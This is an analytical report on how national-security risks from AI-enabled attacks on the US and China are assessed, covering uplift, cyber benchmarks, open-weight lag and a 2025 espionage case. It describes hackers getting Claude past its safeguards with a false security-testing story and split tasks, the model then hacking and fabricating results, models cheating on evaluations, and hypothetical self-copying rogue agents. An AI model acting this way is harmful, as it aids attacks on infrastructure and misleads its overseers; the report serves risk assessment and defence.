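# AI-enabled attacks on the United States and China: how the national security risks are assessed

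## What an AI-enabled attack on a state is, and who might carry one out

Artificial intelligence (AI) models are computer programs that learn from large amounts of data to answer questions, write text and computer code and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on their own. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and American and Chinese companies build nearly all of them. The two countries are each other's chief military rival, and both have other enemies. Both also depend on critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as power, water, telecommunications, finance and health care whose failure would harm the whole country. Governments and researchers in both countries have therefore begun to assess how much capable models add to the danger of an attack on the United States or China, either by someone using a model or by an AI system that nobody told to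 attack.

An AI-enabled attack is a hostile act in which an AI model does, or materially helps with, work the attacker would otherwise need people or skills for. For example, a hack qualifies if a model found the way into the victim's network, but not if a chatbot only fixed the spelling in the ransom note.

Uplift is the increase in what an attacker can achieve with AI, compared with what the same attacker could achieve using other available means, such as search engines, textbooks, hired experts and the hacking tools that criminals sell each other. A model that only repeats information found in any library therefore gives no uplift to someone who can use a library. Researchers can measure uplift directly with an uplift study, which compares how people do at a task with and without AI help. At least one AI developer sets a threshold instead. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*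 (2025) quotes a framework that counts a harm only if it is "net new", which means that this attacker could not have done it, at this scale or for this cost, without frontier AI. This definition includes familiar attacks that AI makes larger or less expensive. For example, if a gang that could always send a thousand fraudulent emails a day can now send a million because of frontier AI, the harm is net new even though the method of fraud is not.

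Likelihood is the probability that a specified attack succeeds within a stated period. Severity is the size of the harm if it does, in deaths, money, or lost ability to govern or defend the country. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a research organisation, calculate risk by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. They estimate this product for a world without useful AI (the baseline) and again with AI, and the difference is the risk that AI adds. A model's high score on a hacking test is evidence about only some of these factors, so it is not a measure of risk by itself.

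### Doing more, and doing something new

AI can raise those factors in two ways, which *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025) calls throughput uplift and capability uplift.

Throughput uplift lets a skilled attacker do more at once. Suppose a ransomware crew (criminals who lock up a victim's files and demand payment) has two people good enough to break into a well-run company. Those two can work on a handful of companies at a time. They might be replaced by AI agents, which are AI models set up to pursue a goal over many steps by using software tools, with little human input. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution in Washington, describes hundreds or thousands of agents searching for weaknesses in parallel and writing custom code as they go. His description appears in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*,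 a set of essays that American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue published in 2026. With that many agents, the crew could work on hundreds of companies without becoming more skilled.

Capability uplift lets unskilled attackers do things they could not do before. Finding a zero-day vulnerability, a software flaw that its maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed, can take an expert months. An untrained person with a grudge could not do it alone. If a model can find the flaw and write the program that exploits it, that person can carry out an attack that used to require expertise.

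AI could increase the number of successful attacks by helping existing attackers try more often or by bringing in new attackers. In a hypothetical example, ten gangs that each try ten times a year and succeed once in a hundred tries would average one success a year. If AI let each gang try fifty times a year, the average would rise to five, even if the gangs were no more skilled. If AI instead brought in a thousand amateurs who each tried once a year at the same odds, they would add an average of ten successes to the original one.

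Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that, in both routes, AI sharply reduces the time or expertise needed for stages of an attack, a requirement that had kept most people out. In March 2025 they judged that models mostly added speed and scale, but that judgement is now dated, as is the model they tested, which solved 11 of 50 hacking challenges. Whether AI helps novice or expert attackers more is still an open question. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of different cyberattacks and found no consistent advantage for either group. Their inputs were estimates from experts and from AI models simulating experts, so the finding reflects organised opinion more than observation.

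### What a scenario has to name

An assessor can estimate the likelihood of an AI attack only for a specific scenario, and published methods differ on what a scenario should include. Murray and colleagues specify an actor, a target and a vector (the type of attack). The Chinese counterpart, Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), specifies a deployment environment, a threat source and an enabling capability. It uses these to set "red lines" for intolerable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warnings.

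A usable scenario for an attack on a state specifies the attacker, the attacker's access to a model, the method, the target, and the effect on the state. Access matters because a person with an ordinary account has to get past the developer's safeguards, and the developer can monitor and close the account. A person with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, faces neither obstacle, since the developer cannot withdraw the model or monitor its use. SaferAI's cyber risk models assume that attackers can fully use a model's dangerous abilities, either by getting past safeguards or by using an open-weight model. This simplifies the estimates but overstates the risk wherever safeguards hold.

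The effect on the state needs its own entry because financial loss is a poor measure of it. The SaferAI team counts all harm in dollars for consistency. But a retailer can lose a billion dollars without affecting national security, while an attack that stops an army's fuel deliveries for a week could matter a great deal even if it does much less financial damage.

### Four kinds of attacker

The United States and China each face the other as a rival power. Both have hackers, weapons scientists and money, but neither has a way to hit the other without being hit back. AI might supply one. Jim Mitre of RAND, an American research organisation, told a US Senate subcommittee that AI might enable a "splendid first cyber strike" that leaves the victim unable to answer in kind (Mitre (2025), *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*). An attacker might also escape retaliation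 if nobody can trace the attack. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, warns that AI could defeat attribution, which is working out who carried out an attack and on whose orders. Generous, Cook and Pruet also expect AI to make long-shot research cheap. A team of half a dozen mathematicians might produce one promising idea for breaking codes in a year, at a cost of perhaps a million dollars. They estimate that generating and testing a thousand candidate methods with AI would cost a few hundred dollars.

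Other states have a government's money and protection but fewer skilled people. Many also lack networks of armed proxies, which take decades of training, arms deliveries and funding to build. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) suggest in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that AI could shorten that time. This is their least confident claim about terrorism, because there is no example of it yet.

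Non-state actors are people or groups, such as criminal gangs or terrorist networks, that do not act for a government. They have usually lacked knowledge, staff and advice they could get safely. A plotter who consults an experienced bomb-maker gets better plans but risks confiding in an informer, while one who works alone makes mistakes. Because an AI model can give advice without involving an accomplice, Kempkey and colleagues expect both more attempts and more successes. They are less confident that attacks will become more severe, since someone still has to carry them out in the physical world. They also do not expect openly available AI to spread hands-on skill. Drug cartels in Mexico carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020 and 260 in the first half of 2023, but Kempkey and colleagues think that what has spread from war zones so far is human skill.

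An AI agent that acts without orders differs from the other actors because the model itself is the attacker. It has technical skill from the start but lacks a body and its own computers, money and electricity. Generous and colleagues worry that threats of sanctions, prosecution or bombing might not deter an agent that can copy itself and secure its own computing power. An agent whose goals differ from what its designers intended could do the damage while pursuing those goals, without hating anyone.

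These four categories overlap in practice. Qi Haotian, an associate professor at Peking University who replied to Chan in the Brookings collection, points out that models, data and skilled people constantly move between state and non-state actors. A gang may sometimes work for a government and sometimes for itself, and any kind of attacker can disguise an operation as someone else's.

### Routes to harm, and what makes them worse

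Chan lists seven ways in which non-state actors could misuse AI. Four are attacks: cyberattacks, deepfakes and misinformation, biological and chemical weapons, and autonomous weapons such as cheap drones that find and strike targets without human control. The other three are better treated as steps toward an attack: phishing (messages that impersonate a colleague or friend to steal access), collecting data to choose targets, and rehearsing a plan against simulated defences. Chan doesn't make this distinction, but assessors need it to avoid counting an intrusion that began with phishing as two attacks. Chan is most concerned about biological weapons, partly because AI might help with spreading a pathogen, which has been an obstacle even for people who could make one.

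Qi broadly accepts the list and asks what turns an entry on it into a national danger. Qi's answer has five dimensions:

- the uplift AI gives, relative to what the attacker could already do
- the scale and speed that automation allows
- the difficulty of attribution
- the coupling of AI with other sensitive fields, such as biology, chemistry or autonomous weapons
- the coupling of AI with weak governance, such as police forces that don't cooperate across borders or platforms that answer to nobody

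Qi's central claim is that systemic risk, which spreads beyond its first victims, comes from combinations of these rather than from any one alone. A biological design tool is most dangerous where laboratories have little oversight, materials cross borders easily and practical know-how circulates online. A deepfake does limited harm by itself, but much more as part of an organised campaign in a country where tensions are already high.

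Qi offers these as illustrations, without data, but arithmetic supports Qi's argument. Suppose an attack requires a design, materials and laboratory work, and a group has a one-in-ten chance of managing each. Its chance of managing all three is one in a thousand. A model that makes the design certain raises that chance to one in a hundred, as would lax controls that make the materials certain to arrive. Together they raise it to one in ten, because the improvements multiply.

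The reasoning is weaker for great powers. Qi writes that the most serious risks tend not to lie at the edge of technological capability. That seems right for a small group, which is short of nearly everything. But a government that already has the materials, laboratories and trained staff may be missing only the capability, which a single technical advance could supply.

That possibility is the first of five problems named in Mitre's testimony on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at or above human level across a wide range of mental tasks. "Wonder weapons" would give whoever got them first a sudden and decisive advantage. "Systemic shifts" would change the balance of power more slowly, in favour of the countries that adopt AGI best. "Empowered nonexperts" would learn to build dangerous weapons from a model acting as a "malicious mentor". "Artificial entities" are AI systems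 that act independently on the world stage. "Instability" is the danger that the race for AGI itself starts a war, perhaps because one side misjudges how close the other is to AGI.

Mitre wrote for American senators, but a planner in Beijing could use the same list with the roles reversed. Three of the five problems involve attackers of the kinds already described. The other two, systemic shifts and instability, involve no attacker, so an attack scenario cannot capture them. A government also cannot work on the five separately, because rushing to get the wonder weapon first makes the race more dangerous. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, later shared the concern about racing, concluding that the pursuit of AGI could raise the risk of military conflict between the United States and China.

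### Does AI put destructive power in many hands?

Mitre's empowered nonexperts are part of a broader argument about what the Los Alamos paper calls democratization. Powerful weapons have always required a great deal of talent, materials or time. AI reduces those requirements, and software is easy to copy. The number of people able to do serious harm should therefore grow, and a larger group is more likely to include someone whom no threat of punishment will deter.

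Zheng Lefeng, another Chinese contributor to Brookings' collection, explains why the methods that kept nuclear weapons from terrorists may fail with AI. Those methods relied on controlling scarce materials, holding governments responsible for what happened on their territory, and a shared view among the major powers that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable. AI has low entry costs, and businesses everywhere sell it and build on it. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings adds that computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive sites that made arms control workable.

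There are good reasons to accept this argument only in part. Mitre grants that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction isn't the same as building one. Generous and colleagues, who take democratization very seriously, wrote in November 2025 that AI did not yet appear to let small groups threaten a nation's survival, though they added that this might be true only of the technology at the time. Kempkey and colleagues make all their forecasts conditional on capable models reaching such groups.

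The argument is strongest where the model's output is itself the weapon, as with malicious code or a forged video. Making a pathogen or an armed drone still requires physical materials, so existing controls on those materials remain partly effective. How effective they remain depends on whether the main obstacle was knowledge or physical execution, which has to be assessed separately for each weapon.

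### "AI could take down the grid"

This is probably the most common worry, but it is too vague to assess as it stands. Murray and colleagues make it somewhat more specific by modeling two acts of sabotage against infrastructure, one at a small facility and one at a large one. In both, the attacker enters through the office network and crosses into the systems that run the machinery. The details below are invented to complete the description.

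| Part of the scenario | A complete version | What the worry left open |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A state-backed team one level below the world's best | Hobbyist, gang, army or runaway agent |
| Access to a model | A downloaded open-weight model, altered so that it no longer refuses, on the team's own machines | Whether anyone could notice the misuse or cut it off |
| Method | Break into the operator's office network, cross to the control systems, open the breakers and disable the tools for closing them | Which steps AI helps with |
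| Target | The control centre of one large regional grid | One substation or a continent |
| Effect on the state | Four million people without power for five days in January, with deaths in hospitals and homes | A nuisance or a national emergency |

Experts can debate how likely the scenario is once it is tied to a set period, such as the next twelve months. The scenario applies equally to a regional operator in the American Midwest or a provincial one in China.

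Specifying the attacker rules out many of the attacks people fear. RAND has a five-level scale for hacking operations, which runs from amateurs to the top-priority work of the most capable states, and the SaferAI team left out attacks on infrastructure by the lowest level as unrealistic. The attackers in the table are at the fourth level. Specifying their access to the model makes the threat more serious. When attackers run the model on their own machines, no company can close their account, so defences that rely on the developer's vigilance don't work.

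The vague version left out the most detail about method. If such a team already gets into office networks nine times in ten, AI help with that step can add almost nothing, however well models do at it in tests. The outcome depends on whether the team can then cross into the control systems, so an assessor needs evidence about that step in particular. The size of the target also matters. The SaferAI team treated small and large facilities separately to see whether AI lets an attacker move up to better-defended ones, which an assessor can't tell if both are described only as "the grid".

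A team this skilled could attempt the whole operation without a model. The danger AI adds is the difference between the team's odds of success with the model and its odds without it. Anyone who says that AI could take down the grid attributes the entire blackout to AI.

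## Testing what AI models can do in a cyberattack

How much a model would improve a skilled team's chances of success depends on which parts of an attack it can carry out. Researchers have tested models on most of these parts, but usually on only one or two at a time.

An attack on a computer network has four broad stages. The attacker finds a way in, perhaps through a software flaw or a stolen password, and then gains control of a machine. They then spread to other machines and finally carry out their aim, such as copying secrets or stopping a pump. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the American defence consultancy Booz Allen, splits the process into seven stages, ending with control of the network. An attack on a state usually has to go further, because controlling a power company's network does not in itself cut off anyone's power.

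Different tests cover different stages:

- Capture-the-flag challenges are puzzles in which a model breaks into a small practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. They test separate skills, mostly from the first two stages.
- Searches for flaws in real software test whether a model can find a way in that nobody knew about.
- Exploit benchmarks give the model a known flaw and ask for an exploit, which is a program that uses the flaw to take control. They test only the second stage.
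- Cyber ranges are simulated networks that a model attacks over many steps. They mainly test gaining control and spreading, and they reach the final effect only if the range includes industrial machinery.

None of these tests whether a model can trick an employee into giving up a password, which is a common way in.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, and withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability. The model scored close to the maximum on most older benchmarks. Those benchmarks also use known flaws, so a high score may only mean that a model has memorized the answer. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) therefore had Mythos Preview look for zero-day vulnerabilities, which cannot have appeared in its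 training data.

The researchers put a program and its source code on a machine cut off from the internet, told the model to find a security flaw, and left it to work on its own. Another copy of the model filtered out trivial reports, and human professionals checked the most serious ones. Within weeks they had found thousands of flaws that the model rated high or critical in severity, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and would have let an attacker crash machines remotely. The search that found it took a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000, which many criminal gangs could afford.

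Mythos Preview differed most from earlier models in its ability to write exploits, without which a flaw is of little use to an attacker. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a complete one by morning, which is an anecdote but a clear example of capability uplift. The model did have limits. For example, it found a flaw in software that separates customers in shared data centres but could not turn it into a working attack. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they worried most about the model's ability to combine small exploits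 into a complete attack.

Outsiders could not check most of these findings at the time because software makers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws, and publishing the rest would have helped attackers. Human reviewers examined 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them, but Anthropic paid the reviewers and had a commercial interest in the result.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) provides an independent check. Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits. It found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5, which the rival American company OpenAI released at about the same time, was about three months ahead.

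The evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws is weaker. Reports of serious flaws from 21 large organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was giving away up to $100 million of computing credits for the search, and that much spending might have produced a surge with an older model too. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already scanned. The security start-up AISLE claimed that even small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw in a short passage of code is easier than finding it in a large program.

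Anthropic's credits were part of Project Glasswing, a programme that gave defenders the model first. The first partners, none of them in China, included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 organisations. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* lists power, water, telecommunications and health care among the new members' fields. Anthropic said it would not release the model widely until it had "highly robust safeguards" against misuse.

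Glasswing can only work if defenders fix the flaws before attackers get a comparable model. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as earlier automated testing tools did, but they accept that attackers could have the advantage for a while.

### Attacks on simulated networks

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has published the most detailed results on longer attacks. Its test range "The Last Ones" imitates a small company's network of about 20 machines. A full takeover requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, though it averaged 22, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

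The blackout scenario depended on whether the attacker could cross from an office network into the systems that run machinery. The closest public evidence comes from "Cooling Tower", which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested got stuck in the office network, so the test didn't measure its skill at attacking machinery. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version completed the attack a few weeks later. This shows that a model can cross from office systems into machinery controls at least some of the time, although the evidence comes from one simulated plant.

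In December 2026 AISI published results for "Zero Energy", a harder range than The Last Ones. It has stronger security controls, and its builders did not plant a route for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two new OpenAI models solved the range in every run they completed, while an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved it.

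| Simulated network | Model | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, first version tested | none |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
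| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated technical fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. However, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a set-up error gave the model a head start.

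Real products are harder to attack than this perfect score suggests. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, had GPT-6 Astra attack real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives success rates of 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones, and the model solved none in the top "elite" category. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 14%, 15% and 17%. Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so human judgments of difficulty may be a poor guide to what is difficult for a model.

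AISI also tracks how long a human expert would take to do the tasks that models can do. Under its standard limits, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI calculated that the length of task that models can do at that success rate had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend, but AISI cannot say by how much. The longest task in its collection takes an expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six tasks estimated at eight hours or more every time.

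### A broken signature scheme

All of these tests involve mistakes in particular programs or networks, which their owners can fix, but a weakness in cryptography can affect everyone who uses the same mathematics. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that Mythos Preview and one researcher had found an attack on HAWK, a method for producing digital signatures. Computers use these signatures to check, for instance, that a software update comes from its maker. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand future quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review.

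The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength, which cryptographers measure in bits. Each additional bit doubles the attacker's work, so cutting a scheme's strength from 128 bits to 64, for example, makes it about 18 billion billion times easier to break. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Nobody had deployed it, so the discovery put no real system in danger and probably prevented a future problem.

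Generous and colleagues at Los Alamos predicted that AI would make long-shot codebreaking research cheap, and HAWK's failure is an example. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of usage, far more than the few hundred dollars they imagined but a trivial sum for a government. A rival state that made such a discovery about a widely used scheme would have strong reasons to keep it secret. But HAWK was new, so its failure is weak evidence about the security of older schemes that cryptographers have attacked for decades.

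### What the tests leave out

The tests' largest omission is a defender. AISI's early ranges had no security staff or defensive software, and nobody was monitoring Zero Energy either. The early ranges also had no penalty for setting off alarms. The results therefore overstate the danger to a well-guarded network. As a hypothetical illustration, if each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones carried a 5% chance of alerting someone who could stop the attack, only about one attack in five would get through undetected. But an alert helps only if someone acts on it in time. Many organisations have no night shift, so a five-hour attack could begin and end while the responsible staff are asleep. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations after the Zero Energy result to reassess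 their resilience now.

The tests make an attacker's job easier in other ways too. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower start with the attacker already inside the network, so they don't test whether a model can break in. The Last Ones also contains a route that its designers built for the attacker. Equipment is a particular obstacle to attacks on infrastructure, because power stations and waterworks run on machinery of many makes and ages, some of it altered on site and poorly documented. A model that can attack one simulated plant may therefore be unable to attack a real one. The index of AISI's research lists a July 2026 finding that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. A model that takes a shortcut to the answer has not shown that it could carry out the attack.

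Testers switch off a model's safeguards to see what it can do, so the results overstate what an ordinary customer could get from it. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of cyber requests written to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, about one in twelve requests to Astra would still get through. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting at least one request through, although OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers risky. The results without safeguards are the relevant ones for an attacker who has an open-weight or stolen model.

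Other omissions make the tests understate the danger, mostly because testers work with small budgets. AISI limited each run on its early ranges to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and performance was still improving at that limit. Such a run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, so a government willing to spend a million dollars could make nearly 12,000 attempts. It might need only one to succeed, although on a real network the failures could alert the victim. AISI allowed just 2.5 million tokens on its shorter tasks, because without that cap the best models succeeded too often for it to measure a time horizon.

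AISI also gave models only simple supporting software. Booz Allen argues that testing a model in isolation "materially understates the risk", because attackers will combine it with better tools. Booz Allen is a consultancy that works on cyber defence, so it gains when clients take the threat seriously, but AISI accepts the same point about its own tests. Neither AISI's ranges nor its time-horizon tasks measure what a model and a skilled human can do together. When a model gets stuck at step 20, a state's hacking team can solve the problem and let the model continue.

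The lack of defenders in these tests hardly matters for a small organisation with outdated software and nobody monitoring its systems, and the tests probably understate the danger to it. Nobody outside government can tell from these tests whether a frontier model would succeed against a well-run military network. Most power and water companies fall somewhere between these two cases.

### How long a capability stays restricted

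Glasswing's partners had a head start only until someone else released a comparable model. American companies did so within months, although with safeguards. By July 2026, four publicly released closed models (those whose developers keep the parameters private) had solved The Last Ones.

Open-weight models, which no developer can withdraw, matter more to this estimate, and Chinese companies make the best ones. In July 2026 AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put their lag behind the frontier at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The estimate is a range because the lag depends on the kind of test. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, matched February's Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks, but on long attacks it only matched Opus 4.5 from the previous November. The open-weight models were also cheaper. A full run on The Last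 Ones cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, though V4-Pro did not get as far.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was the next Chinese model to take the lead. AISI tested it jointly with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones, against 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser, it never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run its own commands on the target. The best American models did so on an average of 20 flaws. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting any of these tasks.

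In December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Moonshot's next model had caught up with Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger security, although neither model could complete AISI's hardest range. Moonshot released the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June. Mythos 5 is slightly stronger than Mythos Preview, so anyone could download the kind of ability that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release in April about seven months later, at least for attacks on simulated networks.

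Some Chinese security firms have claimed that their tools match Mythos. To make a convincing case, they would need exploit results that outsiders had checked. A long list of newly found flaws would not be enough, because Epoch's analysis suggests that earlier models could already find many flaws and that Mythos Preview's clearest lead was in writing exploits. Kimi K3 failed to take full control on any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, which was a good reason to doubt the firms' claims in July. Kimi K3.1 Pro makes comparable tools more plausible, but it does not show that any particular firm had one earlier.

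American officials have a different explanation for China's progress. In September 2026 the United States accused Chinese developers of distillation, which means training a model on a rival model's outputs, and China denied it. Test scores cannot settle the dispute, because a distilled model and an independently built one can score the same. The Decoder, a technology news site, suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind on exploits. This is plausible if the outputs came from public versions of American models, which refuse most requests for exploits and so would have provided few examples to train on.

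How long future American leads last will depend partly on how much Chinese developers rely on distillation. If they rely on it heavily, American companies could extend their lead by detecting and closing the accounts that collect their models' answers. Otherwise, those measures would achieve little, and the lead would depend more on each country's researchers and computing power.

Theft could end a head start immediately. Distillation produces an imitation of a model, but a spy who copied the parameters would have the model itself and could remove its safeguards, as anyone can with an open-weight model. Running it would cost little by a government's standards. Glasswing's partners use Mythos Preview through Anthropic's service, so a dishonest employee at one of them could misuse an account but could not copy the parameters. The main protection is therefore the developer's own security, which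 none of these benchmarks measures. Estimates based on the usual lag assume that this security holds.

AISI was publishing tests of GPT-6 Astra by late September 2026. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one with similar skills would arrive between late January and late April 2027. This estimate is rough because it is based on a handful of models, and AISI warned in July that its figures did not predict whether open-weight developers would reproduce the biggest recent jumps. Defenders may need all of that time. When Anthropic reports a flaw to a software maker, its rules allow up to 135 days, more than four months, before Anthropic publishes the details, and users must then install the fix.

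## Reading the record of attacks that used AI

A test shows what a model can do when a researcher asks it to. A real attack also shows that somebody wanted to do harm, whether the method worked against a live network with its usual defences, and what the victim lost. But it doesn't show how the same hackers would have done without AI, so even a well-documented case gives only indirect evidence of how much AI helped.

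### The espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025

In mid-September 2025, investigators at Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, the company's AI agent for programmers. They spent ten days working out what the users were doing and closed accounts as they found them. Anthropic's report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributed the operation with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

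The hackers chose the targets and built software that connected Claude to freely available hacking tools. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with attacks, so the hackers claimed to work for a legitimate security company testing a client's defences. They also split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude then mapped the targets' networks, found flaws and wrote exploits. Once inside, it collected passwords, tried them on other machines, and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service.

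Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of this hands-on work. People made perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion campaign, such as whether to move from scouting a target to breaking in and which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours on a break-in, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the exploit. Claude also made things up, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as secret, so the hackers had to check its results. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

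The 80–90% figure measures the share of the work Claude did, which can overstate how much Claude added. Hackers have long automated some of that work with network scanners and password crackers, which this group used too. A well-funded state group might have broken into the same few organisations without Claude, given more people or more time. Hackers whom American officials link to the Chinese state had already got deep into American infrastructure and telephone networks in the Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon campaigns, before models could do this kind of work. The best-supported conclusion is that Claude gave the group throughput uplift by letting it pursue many targets at once with little human effort.

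### Missing evidence and commercial interests

Some people were alarmed. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* quotes Senator Chris Murphy's prediction that "this is going to destroy us" without quick regulation. Many security specialists were less impressed, and Toby Murray's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (2025) sets out their objections. Investigators who report a break-in usually publish indicators of compromise, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers, so that other organisations can check whether the same intruder has broken into their systems. Anthropic published none. It also named no victims and gave no evidence for its attribution, so outsiders could not check who was responsible.

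Murray, who works at the University of Melbourne, also found the claims unsurprising, because much of hacking resembles programming. He suggested that Claude's fabrications might explain why so few of the intrusions succeeded. That is possible, but nobody has published how often this group gets into similar organisations without AI. Even one success may be enough for a spy agency, and a handful would be a large improvement if the group normally succeeds once in thirty attempts.

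Anthropic had a commercial interest in the story. It sells AI to defenders, and it ended its account by advising security teams to use AI for defence. But it also made embarrassing admissions: hackers had used a false story to get past Claude's safeguards, and Claude had then given them misleading reports of its results. A company that only wanted publicity would have had good reason to leave out those details.

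The day after publication, Anthropic corrected an exaggerated claim about the attack's speed, from "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second. It partly answered the main objection in its September 2026 threat report, which includes indicators of compromise for several newer operations, but these don't help anyone check the 2025 case. *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun*, published in Just Security, acknowledges doubts about how effective the campaign was but argues that the method will spread as models improve. Anthropic said in its September report that the method had already spread to criminals and lone activists as well as states.

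### How to grade a case

The argument over the 2025 campaign involved several disagreements at once. Some critics doubted how much AI had done, others doubted that it had made much difference, and few asked what the break-ins had cost any government. An assessor can grade each case by answering three questions separately:

- Did the attacker use AI? The developer's own logs are the best evidence. Investigators can also find AI tools on an attacker's server or recognise a model's style in a piece of code, which is less certain. An attacker's boasts are worth least.
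- Did AI matter? This is the question of uplift. A change in the number of victims, the speed or the skill required is better evidence than the share of work that AI did.
- Did the result threaten a state or only a firm? Stolen customer records are usually a firm's problem. Stolen military plans, or access to the controls of a power grid, are a state's.

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Anthropic researchers Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) scored 832 accounts that the company had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account out of 100 by adding up points for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign scored 100. The share of accounts that scored medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second.

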